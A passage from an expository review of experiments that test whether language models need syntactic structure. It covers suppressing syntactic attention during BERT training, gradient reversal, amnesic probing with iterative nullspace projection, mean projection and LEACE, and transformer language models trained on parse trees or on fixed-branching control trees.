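| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 59 | 63 | 74 | 77 |
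| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 69 | 73 | 67 | 62 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 | 75 | 76 |

The penalty prevented the jump in UAS and the usual sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy. After 300,000 steps, the penalised model scored 62 percent on BLiMP, no better than the model of five-word sequences in the original BLiMP study. Chen and colleagues conclude that complex grammatical abilities need syntactic attention to develop.

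The averages are imprecise because each setting had only three runs. At 300,000 steps, the ordinary and penalised models' BLiMP scores each have a standard error of 5 points, so the size of the 13-point gap between them is quite uncertain. The smaller gap at 100,000 steps was statistically significant by the paper's test.

The penalised model was also worse at predicting words, so its BLiMP score could have fallen simply because it was a worse model overall. In the table, however, its loss after 300,000 steps was 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary model's 1.77 after 100,000 steps. Their GLUE scores were also close, at 73 and 74 percent, but the penalised model scored 62 percent on BLiMP, compared with 74 for the ordinary model. Weaker word prediction therefore does not explain the difference in their BLiMP scores.

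The reward lowered the word-prediction loss early in training but raised it later. By 100,000 steps, the rewarded model was worse than the penalised one on both loss and GLUE, yet it matched the ordinary model on BLiMP. Extra syntactic attention therefore harmed most of what the model had to learn, but not its grammar. It also did little to improve grammar, since the 2-point lead at 300,000 steps is well within the uncertainty.

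Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to pass some threshold. In the rewarded model, BLiMP accuracy jumped before UAS had stopped rising. A threshold would also explain why they found no correlation between UAS and BLiMP accuracy across 25 publicly released BERTs that differed only in their random seeds, a result that at first seems to contradict the experiment. All of these models were trained in the ordinary way, so all had probably passed the threshold, and comparing them gives poor evidence about a model that never reaches it.

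### A penalty for the first 3,000 steps

Under the penalty, the word-prediction loss dropped at about 6,000 steps, long before the drop in ordinary training, and for a while the penalised model was the best of the three. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was learning another useful strategy that syntactic attention normally crowds out. They then applied the penalty for only part of the training to see whether the network could benefit from both strategies.

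Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps gave the best result. Syntactic attention then appeared sooner and increased more sharply than in ordinary training, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, this raises the typical probability of the correct word by about 2 percent. By 300,000 steps, the two losses were equal.

Some of this small advantage may come from selection. Chen and colleagues tried several lengths of suppression, picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, and reported the improvement on that same measure. They also did not try penalising an unrelated attention pattern for the first 3,000 steps, so the benefit may not depend on syntax.

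The timing of the change mattered more than the amount of suppression. Models did worst on every measure when the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, in the middle of the early drop in loss. When it ended later, UAS never made its sudden jump, but the damage to loss, GLUE and BLiMP was limited. This weakens the claim that syntactic attention is necessary, because a model without this jump could still acquire much of the grammatical ability once the penalty was gone. Chen and colleagues accept that models eventually find other ways to represent some of these abilities.

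### Needed for learning or needed afterwards

Chen and colleagues argue that no study of a finished model can establish whether the model needed a particular structure in order to learn. A probe can find structures that the model does not use, and they compare these to spandrels, which in evolutionary biology are traits, possibly including the human chin, that arise as side effects of other traits.

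Switching off part of a trained model is a stronger test, but it can mislead in both directions. Removing a head may hurt performance because the rest of the network has adapted to its output, even if a network trained without that head would have done equally well. Removing it may also do no harm even though the head mattered earlier in training, since it could have been essential at 25,000 steps and redundant by 300,000.

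In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. In "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend from "is" only to "bed", then compared the probabilities of "blooming", which suits a flower, and "made", which suits a bed. They scaled the model's preference between the two words so that 1 matches its preference after "The flower is" and 0 matches its preference after "The bed is". Over 46 such sentences, the intervention lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the correct noun as the subject.

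Redirecting four randomly chosen heads sometimes had as much influence as redirecting the subject heads. Timkey and Linzen repeatedly resampled the sentences and the random heads. Redirecting the random heads had the larger effect on the choice between two words in 12.3 percent of the samples, too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. It had the larger effect on the probabilities of all possible next words in 3.5 percent, below their 5 percent threshold. They suggest that information about the subject is also available elsewhere in the network, or that the subject heads mattered more earlier in training. They could not test the second idea because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

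Checkpoints of other models show that heads can change roles. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced the parts of Pythia models that control subject-verb agreement. In the model with about a billion weights, two heads controlled agreement early in training, and a different head controlled it later, after the behaviour had already stabilised. Testing only the final model would miss the two earlier heads. However, a diffuse collection of neurons handled agreement at first, so the specialised heads may not have been what enabled the model to learn agreement.

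Aoyama and Wilcox intervened both during and after training to find out why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in pretraining. Removing single heads from trained models did not give a consistent answer, since no correlation between a head's specialisation and the effect of removing it remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Penalising syntactic attention during training tended to improve the final model's fit to reading times.

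Aoyama and Wilcox partially replicated the grammatical result by applying the same penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, with λ at 0, 0.001 and 0.01. At 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and at 0.01 it hardly rose at all. BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest at 0.01. The effect therefore extends beyond BERT and grows with the size of the penalty.

### Does the penalty suppress only syntax?

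Attention between syntactically linked words carries more than grammatical information. In "She drank strong tea", attention from "tea" to "strong" could help a network learn that these two words often occur together, unlike "powerful" and "tea". The penalty discourages this attention whatever its purpose. A network might therefore fail on minimal pairs because it lost a convenient way to pass all kinds of information between words, rather than because its heads failed to specialise in syntax.

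Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention could affect some related factor. They respond that it targets internal syntax closely, and that any other cause would have to be strongly associated with syntactic attention. They also point out that the rise in BLiMP accuracy followed the jump in UAS even when brief suppression changed when UAS jumped. This is good evidence that the two are linked, but the same pattern would also appear if both depended on a more general ability to use nearby words.

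Their examination of the penalised model suggests that the penalty did have a more general effect. They hid one word in short stretches of text and measured the probability that the model gave it. The penalised model first improved on the longest stretches, starting at around 6,000 steps, and only later on shorter ones. The ordinary model improved on all lengths at about the same time, although its checkpoints were too far apart to rule out a sequence. The penalised model also gave less attention to the nearest words. Chen and colleagues infer that its alternative strategy relies on the meaning of distant words instead of local structure. (Their account of how concentrated its attention was is inconsistent, since the text gives it a higher entropy than the ordinary model's and a figure caption gives it a lower one.)

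Linked words in English are often neighbours, so penalising attention between them also partly penalises local attention. A control could separate the two effects by penalising attention between unlinked words at the same distances and with the same strength. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as far, the loss of local information would be enough to explain the drop. Aoyama and Wilcox also penalised a different pattern, attention that helps a model continue repeated sequences, and found that this made the model worse at using earlier context. But they reported BLiMP scores only for the syntactic penalty, so this experiment can't serve as the control.

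Comparing grammatical phenomena would also help, because in some minimal pairs the words that must agree are not linked by a dependency. In "The cats annoy Tim", the verb must agree with "cats", and the penalty discourages attention between them. In "The boy saw himself", the pronoun must agree with "boy", but both words depend on "saw", so direct attention between them incurs no penalty. If the penalised model failed equally on both kinds of sentence, the loss of direct attention between agreeing words could not fully explain its failures.

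Chen and colleagues come closest to this comparison with the models for which the penalty was removed at different times. The model whose penalty was removed at about 6,000 steps had the lowest accuracy on every phenomenon except ellipsis (sentences that leave out a repeated word). The damage therefore extended beyond pairs that depend on a direct link. But this model also had the worst loss and GLUE score, so its low accuracy across phenomena could reflect generally poor training.

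The penalty experiment therefore supports a somewhat narrower conclusion than the paper's. BERT developed much weaker grammatical preferences when training discouraged direct attention between syntactically linked words. It remains uncertain whether BERT needed attention heads specialised by grammatical relation, or only the ability to combine information from linked words.

### Lasting traces of early training on part of a grammar

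The model that had the penalty for only 3,000 steps ended up with the same loss as an ordinary model. At the end of the analysis, however, its word probabilities still differed from an ordinary model's by more than those of two ordinary models with different seeds usually differ. Its internal representations, as measured by CKA, had become about as similar to an ordinary model's as those of two ordinary models are to each other.

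Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, looked for traces of early training in a setting where they knew the grammar completely. They generated text from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for expanding symbols into sequences of symbols. One grammar is modeled on Python and has a rule that expands an "if" statement into the word "if", a condition and a block of code. The rules that generate conditions are themselves a grammar, which the paper calls a subgrammar.

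They trained one group of 30 small transformers on the full grammar from the start. A second group learned only a subgrammar for the first 10 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and the full grammar for the remaining 45. Both groups trained for the same total number of epochs without grammatical labels, so only the order of the training text differed.

Schulz and colleagues then used CKA to compare all 435 pairs of networks within each group. The table gives the average similarity of their attention layers' outputs after training.

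| Layers | Epochs on the subgrammar | Full-grammar text: from scratch | after subgrammar | Subgrammar text: from scratch | after subgrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.298 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.249 | 0.303 | 0.288 | 0.348 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.249 | 0.323 | 0.295 | 0.347 |

Networks trained first on the subgrammar learned more similar representations, even of full-grammar text, which they had trained on for fewer epochs. The effect was mostly in the attention layers. In the feed-forward layers, similarity rose slightly in some settings and fell slightly in others.

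Less training on the full grammar might itself leave networks more alike. For networks trained from scratch, similarity on full-grammar text fell only from 0.258 to 0.249 when training lasted 10 epochs longer, which suggests that this effect is small. A more serious gap is that no group started with an unrelated grammar. Any shared early training might lead differently initialised networks to similar solutions, and CKA does not show which features they share.

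Among the best quarter of the two-layer networks, early subgrammar training raised the average cosine similarity between the attention vectors of subgrammar-only sequences from 0.660 to 0.743, and between those of sequences with no subgrammar material from 0.835 to 0.876. It also widened the separation between the two types of sequence. The networks had therefore retained a grammatical distinction that their early training introduced.

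These traces did not reliably make the networks better at the full grammar. Early subgrammar training lowered the final loss in two-layer networks but not in four-layer ones. Networks trained from scratch did not need to learn the parts first, since their losses on the different subgrammars fell in parallel.

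## Training a model to lose a linguistic property

Chen and colleagues penalised syntactic attention while BERT was still learning to predict words. A researcher can also train an encoder until a classifier can no longer predict a property from the encoder's vectors. If the network still does its main task well, the property was not necessary for that task. This addresses whether a network uses what it encodes, which probes leave open.

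### Encoded but useless

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on entailment using sentence pairs in which one linguistic property never varied. From a dataset of about 393,000 pairs, they selected 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the right answer. They built similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs from the full dataset, where tense and number vary.

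They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present and singular from plural. The words that reveal the answer differed between the probes' training and test sentences, so the probes could not succeed by memorising them. The table gives probe accuracy for an encoder that averages the states of a bidirectional LSTM; guessing would score 50 percent.

| Property | Initial word vectors | Property varied in training (%) | Property was constant (%) |
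|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making a property useless for entailment barely changed how well a probe could detect it. Starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's scores by 10 to 20 points, so much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors rather than from learning entailment.

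The rules that selected the sentences agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 88 to 89 percent of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues generated strings of the letters "a" and "b", and defined one string as entailing another if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a "c" at a random position after the first letter in half the strings. An LSTM learned the task perfectly, and a classifier trained on its frozen states detected whether a string contained a "c" with 90.3 percent accuracy. Smaller encoders retained less of this useless information, which suggests that a network may keep a property simply because it has room.

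### Reversing the error signal

Gradient reversal trains an encoder to hide a property. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) to help a network trained on data from one source work on data from another. They trained the encoder to produce features from which a classifier could not identify the source.

The network has the same parts as in joint training: an encoder with weights θ, a main output layer with weights ψ, and a property classifier with weights φ. A reversal layer, which has no trainable weights, sits between the encoder and the property classifier. Each training step works as follows:

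1. The encoder computes its vectors and sends them to both output layers. The reversal layer passes them on unchanged.
2. The main output layer and the property classifier each compute a loss and adjust their own weights to lower it.
3. Both error signals travel back towards the encoder. The reversal layer multiplies the property classifier's signal by −λ.
4. The encoder adds the two signals and updates its weights, which lowers the main loss and raises the property loss.

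With η as the step size, the three updates are

ψ ← ψ − η ∂ℓ_main/∂ψ

φ ← φ − η ∂ℓ/∂φ

θ ← θ − η (∂ℓ_main/∂θ − λ ∂ℓ/∂θ)

Replacing −λ with +λ in the last line gives ordinary joint training. (*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) fixes the reversal layer's multiplier at −1 and applies λ to the classifier's loss instead.)

Suppose an encoder represents an adjective by a single number, v = 1, and the classifier gives "adjective" a probability of σ(2v), or 0.88. If training could adjust v directly with a step size of 1, joint training would raise v to 1.24 and make the adjective easier to recognise. Reversal with λ = 1 would lower v to 0.76. At v = 0, the probability would be 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

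The encoder can also reverse how it represents the property instead of removing it. If adjectives came to have negative values and all other words positive ones, the classifier would always be wrong, but reversing its answers would identify every adjective. The classifier therefore has to keep learning, and its failure is poor evidence that the property is gone.

### A new classifier against the same encoder

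Ravichander and colleagues demonstrated this problem on their letter strings. They used gradient reversal to hide the letter "c", then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to find it. The table gives accuracy in percent when "c" occurred at random.

| λ | Entailment | Classifier used in reversal | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | – | 90.3 |
| 0.5 | 100.0 | 47.8 | 95.3 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 94.5 |
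| 1.5 | 100.0 | 42.7 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 38.9 | 96.9 |

At λ = 5, the original classifier seemed to have failed because it did worse than guessing, but reversing its answers would have made it right 61 percent of the time. The new classifier did better than the original without any reversal. The encoder's vectors therefore still depended on whether the string contained a "c".

A larger λ did not reliably remove more of the property. When "c" appeared only in premises beginning with "a", λ = 0.5 lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 93.6 to 62.3 percent, but λ = 2 raised it to almost 100 percent. Changing the size of the classifier used in reversal sometimes helped, though the best size depended on the setting.

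Ravichander and colleagues concluded that a network does not need a property if it keeps its accuracy after training has really suppressed that property. In their view, the property may still be irrelevant if accuracy falls, because suppression can make the main task harder to learn for other reasons.

### Adjectives and sentiment

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) used gradient reversal to estimate how much a concept affects a classifier's predictions. In one experiment, they studied how adjectives affect a classifier that judges whether a review is positive or negative. Comparing reviews that have many adjectives with reviews that have few would not isolate this effect, because the reviews may also differ in other ways.

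They gave BERT a further stage of training before it learned the sentiment task. The loss in this stage was

L = L_words + L_next + L_protect − λ L_remove

The first two terms are the losses for BERT's two pretraining tasks. For L_remove, Feder and colleagues hid all the adjectives and an equal number of other words, and trained a classifier to tell which hidden words were adjectives. When "lovely" is hidden in "It's a lovely table", the context suggests an adjective, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make this harder for the classifier to detect. L_protect is the loss for part-of-speech tagging on all words except adjectives. It discourages the encoder from losing other grammatical information along with the information about adjectives.

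Feder and colleagues then trained one sentiment classifier on ordinary BERT and another on the altered BERT. They estimated the effect of adjectives as the average difference between the two classifiers' predictions:

effect = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_c |p_c(x_i) − p′_c(x_i)|

Here p_c(x_i) is the probability the ordinary classifier assigns to class c for review x_i, p′_c(x_i) is the probability the altered classifier assigns, and N is the number of reviews. If the two classifiers assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to a review being positive, the probabilities differ by 0.2 for each class, or 0.4 in total.

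To check the estimate, they deleted the adjectives from the reviews and measured how much the ordinary classifier's predictions changed. They did this for three versions of the dataset, which differed in how strongly the proportion of adjectives correlated with the label. The last column comes from comparing the ordinary classifier's average predictions for different reviews, without deleting any words.

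| Correlation in the data | Effect of deleting adjectives | Estimate from altered BERT | Comparison of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| 0.40 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 |
| 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |

The estimates from altered BERT are within 0.031 of the measured effects and rise sharply where those effects do. The simple comparison misses most of the effect.

The close match is somewhat surprising, because deleting "lovely" removes the word's meaning as well as its grammatical category, while the altered BERT still receives the word as input. The similar numbers therefore do not show that the altered BERT had lost exactly the information that deletion removes.

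The two sentiment classifiers are also trained separately, so they can disagree for reasons unrelated to adjectives. Because the method uses absolute differences, these disagreements add up instead of canceling. This may explain why it overestimated small effects in another experiment, on identifying emotions in template sentences. With balanced training data, the measured effect of changing the gender of the person in the sentence was 0.086, and the estimate was 0.125. For race, the measured effect was 0.014 and the estimate was 0.046. A BERT trained further on the same text without the removal task would show how much disagreement to expect. Feder and colleagues trained such a model, but their tables of effects do not include a comparison with it.

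They did use it to test whether removal helps when a correlation in the training data is misleading. They trained sentiment classifiers on the data with the 0.76 correlation and tested them on the data with almost none. Accuracy was 75.0 percent with ordinary BERT, 74.4 percent with the further-trained BERT and 79.3 percent with the altered BERT. The improvement therefore came from the added tasks, not the extra exposure to reviews. New classifiers using the altered encoder identified adjectives only slightly better than chance, so removal worked better here than on the letter strings.

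Even if the removal succeeds, the second sentiment classifier can learn to use other clues. A review that calls a film "awful" may also say that the writer wants a refund. If such clues fully replaced the adjectives, the two classifiers would agree and the estimated effect would be close to zero, even though the original classifier relied on adjectives. The estimate therefore depends on how much the original classifier uses adjectives and how easily the second can do without them.

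### Removal without retraining

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving BERT's weights unchanged. They removed a property directly from BERT's final vectors and passed the result to its original word-prediction layer, without retraining that layer to adapt to the change.

Their removal method is iterative nullspace projection. It starts by training a linear classifier to predict, for example, parts of speech. The classifier has a weight vector w for each tag, and the method subtracts the part of each word's vector h that lies in the direction of w:

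h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The product w·h′ is zero for every word, so this direction no longer carries any information. Other directions may, so the method trains a new classifier on the altered vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats. It stops when a new linear classifier is at most one point better than always choosing the most common tag.

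Removing any large part of the vectors could harm word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows how often BERT predicted a hidden word correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct, ordinary BERT (%) | Words correct, property removed (%) | Words correct, random directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
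| Part of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Dependency relation | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |

Removing the 12 broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 2.4 for removing random directions. This is good evidence that the word-prediction layer uses something in the part-of-speech directions. The result for dependency relations is uninformative, because BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers and the procedure removed essentially everything.

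A model can encode a linguistic property without relying on it to predict words. A probe identified phrase starts from BERT's representations with 85.5 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent for always choosing the more common answer, but removing this information hardly affected word prediction. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Losing part-of-speech information mainly affected function words. Accuracy fell from 82.3 to 16.6 percent on determiners and from 78.0 to 4.3 percent on conjunctions, but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent on nouns. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". These errors make sense if BERT could no longer predict which part of speech belonged in the gap.

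Elazar and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from earlier layers of BERT and ran the remaining layers as usual. When no input words were masked, removing it at any of the first seven layers lowered probe scores in later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The projection had removed the information a linear classifier could detect, but later layers could make it linearly detectable again from what remained.

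When the word was masked, removing part-of-speech information affected word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could predict parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a property is easiest to probe is therefore not necessarily the layer where removing it most harms word prediction.

### How much else did the projection remove?

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions from the word vectors. Mean projection takes the average vector of all words with a given tag and subtracts the average of all other words. This gives one direction per tag, so removing 12 parts of speech takes 12 directions instead of 240. LEACE also removes few directions, and it has been proven to remove all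 the information a linear classifier could use.

The table gives word-prediction accuracy with no words hidden, where ordinary BERT scores 94.1 percent. The figures in brackets give the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Part of speech, 12 tags | Part of speech, 45 tags | Dependency relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection, original study | 61.9 (89.7) | 12.3 (56.5) | 7.1 (12.3) |
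| Iterative projection, repeated | 73.0 (90.2) | 14.6 (4.9) | 8.7 (4.7) |
| Mean projection | 86.9 (94.1) | 65.4 (93.9) | 79.5 (94.0) |
| LEACE | 90.2 (94.0) | 71.0 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |

In the repeated experiment, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties. By the original study's criterion, these two cases give no evidence that BERT uses the property. The newer methods find an effect for all three properties, but a much smaller one. For the 12 parts of speech, the drop shrinks from 32 points in the original study to 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, so most of the original drop probably came from losing other information. Feder and colleagues had found a similar problem when they used iterative projection to estimate the effect of gender. With balanced data, their estimate was 0.313, while the measured effect was 0.086.

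Random directions are a weak control for the newer methods, since removing 12 of them from a 768-dimensional space changes very little. Directions that separate groups of words may matter more for word prediction, regardless of what the words in each group have in common. A stricter control, based on Hewitt and Liang's idea, would be to assign each word in the vocabulary to one of 12 arbitrary groups and remove the directions that separate those groups.

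As another check, Elazar and colleagues added each word's correct tag back to the altered vectors and trained a new output layer. For hidden words and the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose from 33.3 to 66.5 percent. This is higher than ordinary BERT's 57.0 percent because the correct tag is a clue that BERT does not normally have. The recovery shows that adding the tag can restore the lost accuracy, but not that the projection removed only the tag.

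No method could remove part-of-speech information completely and leave everything else intact. A vector that identifies the word "apple" also reveals that the word is probably a noun. An encoder could hide this from every possible classifier only by making "apple" hard to distinguish from verbs and prepositions, which would ruin word prediction whether or not BERT uses grammatical categories. Linear methods limit this damage by leaving information that a nonlinear classifier, or a later layer of BERT, could still recover.

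### Trading syntax against translation

Amnesic probing tests a network that cannot adjust to the loss of a property, so it may show a large effect even if another network could do the same task without the property. In *Visualizing the Relationship Between Encoded Linguistic Information and Task Performance*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2022) instead trained a series of networks with different amounts of readable linguistic information, so the networks could adjust.

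They placed a layer between the encoder and a property classifier that multiplies the error signal by +λ or −λ. Positive values make the property easier to read and negative ones make it harder. They trained networks with several values of λ, then compared each network's performance on the main task with how much information a probe could extract, which they estimated in the same way as Pimentel and colleagues.

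A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network beats it on translation loss or readable syntax without being worse on the other. Suppose network A has a translation loss of 2.0 and 3.0 bits of readable syntax, B has a loss of 2.1 and 3.3 bits, and C has a loss of 2.2 and 2.9 bits. C is not Pareto-optimal, because A is better on both measures. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, because A translates better and B has more readable syntax. If more syntax always improved translation, a single network would be best on both measures and there would be no trade-off.

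Xiang and colleagues first tried comparing checkpoints from ordinary training. These all contained similar amounts of linguistic information and translated worse than the best network, so comparing them showed little about the trade-off. Training with λ produced a wider range. The main tasks were translation from English to German and Chinese to English, and the linguistic properties were parts of speech and dependency relations.

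Making syntax harder to read from the encoders sharply reduced translation performance. The encoders were trained to translate throughout, so they could have learned another way to do the task. The drop is therefore better evidence that translation needs syntactic information than a similar drop in a frozen network would be. However, other information may also have been damaged, since an encoder that makes a word's part of speech harder to read may also make the word itself harder to identify.

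Making syntax easier to read did not always help. The ordinary transformer was already Pareto-optimal, so no other network did better in one respect without doing worse in the other. The ordinary LSTM was not Pareto-optimal, so training with linguistic labels could improve on it. The value of extra grammatical supervision therefore depended on the network's design as well as the task.

Xiang and colleagues also trained an LSTM language model to hide phonetic information, and its performance dropped only slightly. Gradient reversal therefore does not always seriously harm the main task. But this experiment changed both the task and the property, so it is only a rough control for the translation results. Training the translation encoders to hide phonetic information would show more directly how much of their decline came from losing syntax.

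## Language models trained on parse trees and on meaningless trees

Xiang and colleagues made syntax easier or harder to read from an encoder while it learned to translate. A language model can also learn syntax by predicting each sentence together with its parse tree, written as brackets among the words. Its later predictions can then draw on those brackets. But the brackets make the sequence longer and give the network more steps of computation, which could improve its grammar scores even if the trees were wrong. To separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the syntax, researchers have trained models on trees built without regard to the sentence's grammar.

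### A sentence and its tree in one sequence

In the sentence "Write an essay quickly", "an essay" is a phrase inside a larger phrase. Without labels such as NP, the sentence and its tree can be written as

( Write ( an essay ) quickly )

A generative model predicts this sequence from left to right. After "( Write", it has to choose between another word, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. If x is the sentence, y is its tree and a₁ to a_L are the words and brackets, then

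p(x, y) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(a_L | a₁, …, a_{L−1})

An ordinary language model gives a probability only to the sentence. To compare the two, a researcher has to add up the joint probabilities of the sentence with every possible tree:

p(x) = Σ_y p(x, y)

A sentence's probability is the sum of its joint probabilities with each of its possible trees. If it had only two trees, with joint probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, its probability would be 0.004. Real sentences have far too many trees for an exact sum, so Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, summed over 300 trees sampled from a separate parser. Leaving out trees can only lower the estimated probability, so their perplexities for tree models are upper bounds.

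### Sixteen ways to build the model

Zhao and colleagues mainly studied compositional models, which compute a single vector for each phrase from the vectors of its parts. They trained 16 of them, covering every combination of four choices:

- **Tree shape.** A phrase can have any number of parts, or exactly two. With two parts, the example becomes ( ( Write ( an essay ) ) quickly ).
- **Order.** A top-down model produces an opening bracket before each phrase and a closing bracket after it. A bottom-up model produces only closing brackets, as in "Write an essay ) ) quickly )".
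- **Composition.** The main transformer can compute the phrase vector itself, by attending only to the parts of the phrase (internal composition). Alternatively, a small separate transformer computes it (external composition), which adds about 5 percent more weights.
- **Masking.** Once the model has a vector for "an essay", later predictions can either still attend to the separate words or only to the phrase.

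All the models had the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 and were trained from scratch on the same newspaper text, with trees from an automatic parser. The researchers measured perplexity and syntactic generalisation. The generalisation test covers six groups of grammatical phenomena and compares the probabilities a model assigns to words in context. After "The author next to the senators", for example, "is" should be more probable than "are". The score is the percentage of comparisons that match the grammatical prediction.

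| Tree | Order | Composition | Perplexity, words visible | Perplexity, words masked | Generalisation, words visible | Generalisation, words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Bottom-up | External | 20.51 | 24.15 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| Binary | Bottom-up | Internal | 19.99 | 21.32 | 77.5 | 79.7 |
| Binary | Top-down | External | 23.62 | 27.21 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| Binary | Top-down | Internal | 22.02 | 26.50 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
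| Non-binary | Bottom-up | External | 23.85 | 24.07 | 40.8 | 51.8 |
| Non-binary | Bottom-up | Internal | 19.36 | 22.01 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| Non-binary | Top-down | External | 20.88 | 25.15 | 51.1 | 51.9 |
| Non-binary | Top-down | Internal | 18.11 | 22.30 | 78.1 | 75.6 |

A model trained on the words alone had a perplexity of 17.31 and a generalisation score of 64.1. Twelve of the 16 designs beat it on generalisation, by 9 to 18 points, but none matched its perplexity. The four that scored lower on generalisation all combined non-binary trees with external composition. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small external network could not handle phrases with varying numbers of parts.

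Masking the words inside finished phrases raised perplexity in all eight pairs of models, but it improved generalisation with binary trees, presumably because the model had to put more information into its phrase vectors. The model with the best grammar score, 82.4, had a perplexity almost 7 points higher than the word-only model's.

It is less clear how much composition contributed. Zhao and colleagues compared their designs with a model that predicts non-binary trees top-down but computes no phrase vectors. It scored 73.1, below all twelve successful designs. But the same kind of model scored 78.1 when it predicted binary trees top-down and 78.6 when it predicted them bottom-up. For binary trees, composition therefore changed the score by between −1.1 and +3.8 points. Most of the improvement over the word-only model came from predicting the trees.

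### Trees that always branch the same way

To test whether the content of the trees mattered, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with trees that had the same shape for every sentence. A left-branching tree groups the first two words, then adds one word at a time:

( ( ( Write an ) essay ) quickly )

A right-branching tree starts from the end:

( Write ( an ( essay quickly ) ) )

The idea resembles Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes, except that here the whole network is trained on the arbitrary structure. None of the models in the table computes phrase vectors.

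| Training sequence | Perplexity | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 17.31 | 64.1 |
| Parser's trees, non-binary | 19.97 | 73.1 |
| Parser's trees, binary | 22.68 | 78.1 |
| Always left-branching | 21.93 | 54.2 |
| Always right-branching | 21.22 | 42.5 |

Zhao and colleagues compared the fixed trees with the parser's non-binary trees, but the parser's binary trees are a closer match. A top-down binary tree for n words always has n − 1 pairs of brackets. The last three models therefore processed sequences of equal length, so extra tokens and computation cannot explain why the one with real trees scored 24 to 36 points higher.

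The models rank differently on perplexity. The parser's binary trees led to higher perplexity than either kind of fixed tree, so general word prediction was no better with real syntax.

The fixed trees seem to have hurt performance, since both models trained on them scored below the word-only model. This makes them a poor baseline for measuring how much real trees help. The gain over the word-only model is the better estimate, and it was 9 points with non-binary trees and 14 with binary ones.

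Some of the harm may arise because the left-branching model has to predict a sentence's length before its first word. The tree for a 20-word sentence, for example, begins with 19 opening brackets. In the generalisation test, Zhao and colleagues allowed no more than three opening brackets in a row, and they don't mention a different limit for the control. If the same limit applied, the left-branching model could not have produced its usual tree for any sentence longer than four words.

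The right-branching model did not have this problem, because its trees never have two opening brackets in a row. Its trees are also sometimes correct. For example, ( John ( ate ( the apple ) ) ) is both the right-branching tree and the real parse of "John ate the apple". Even so, this model had the lowest score of the five. Another control could give each sentence the real tree of a different sentence of the same length, which would keep the usual variety of tree shapes but remove their connection to the words.

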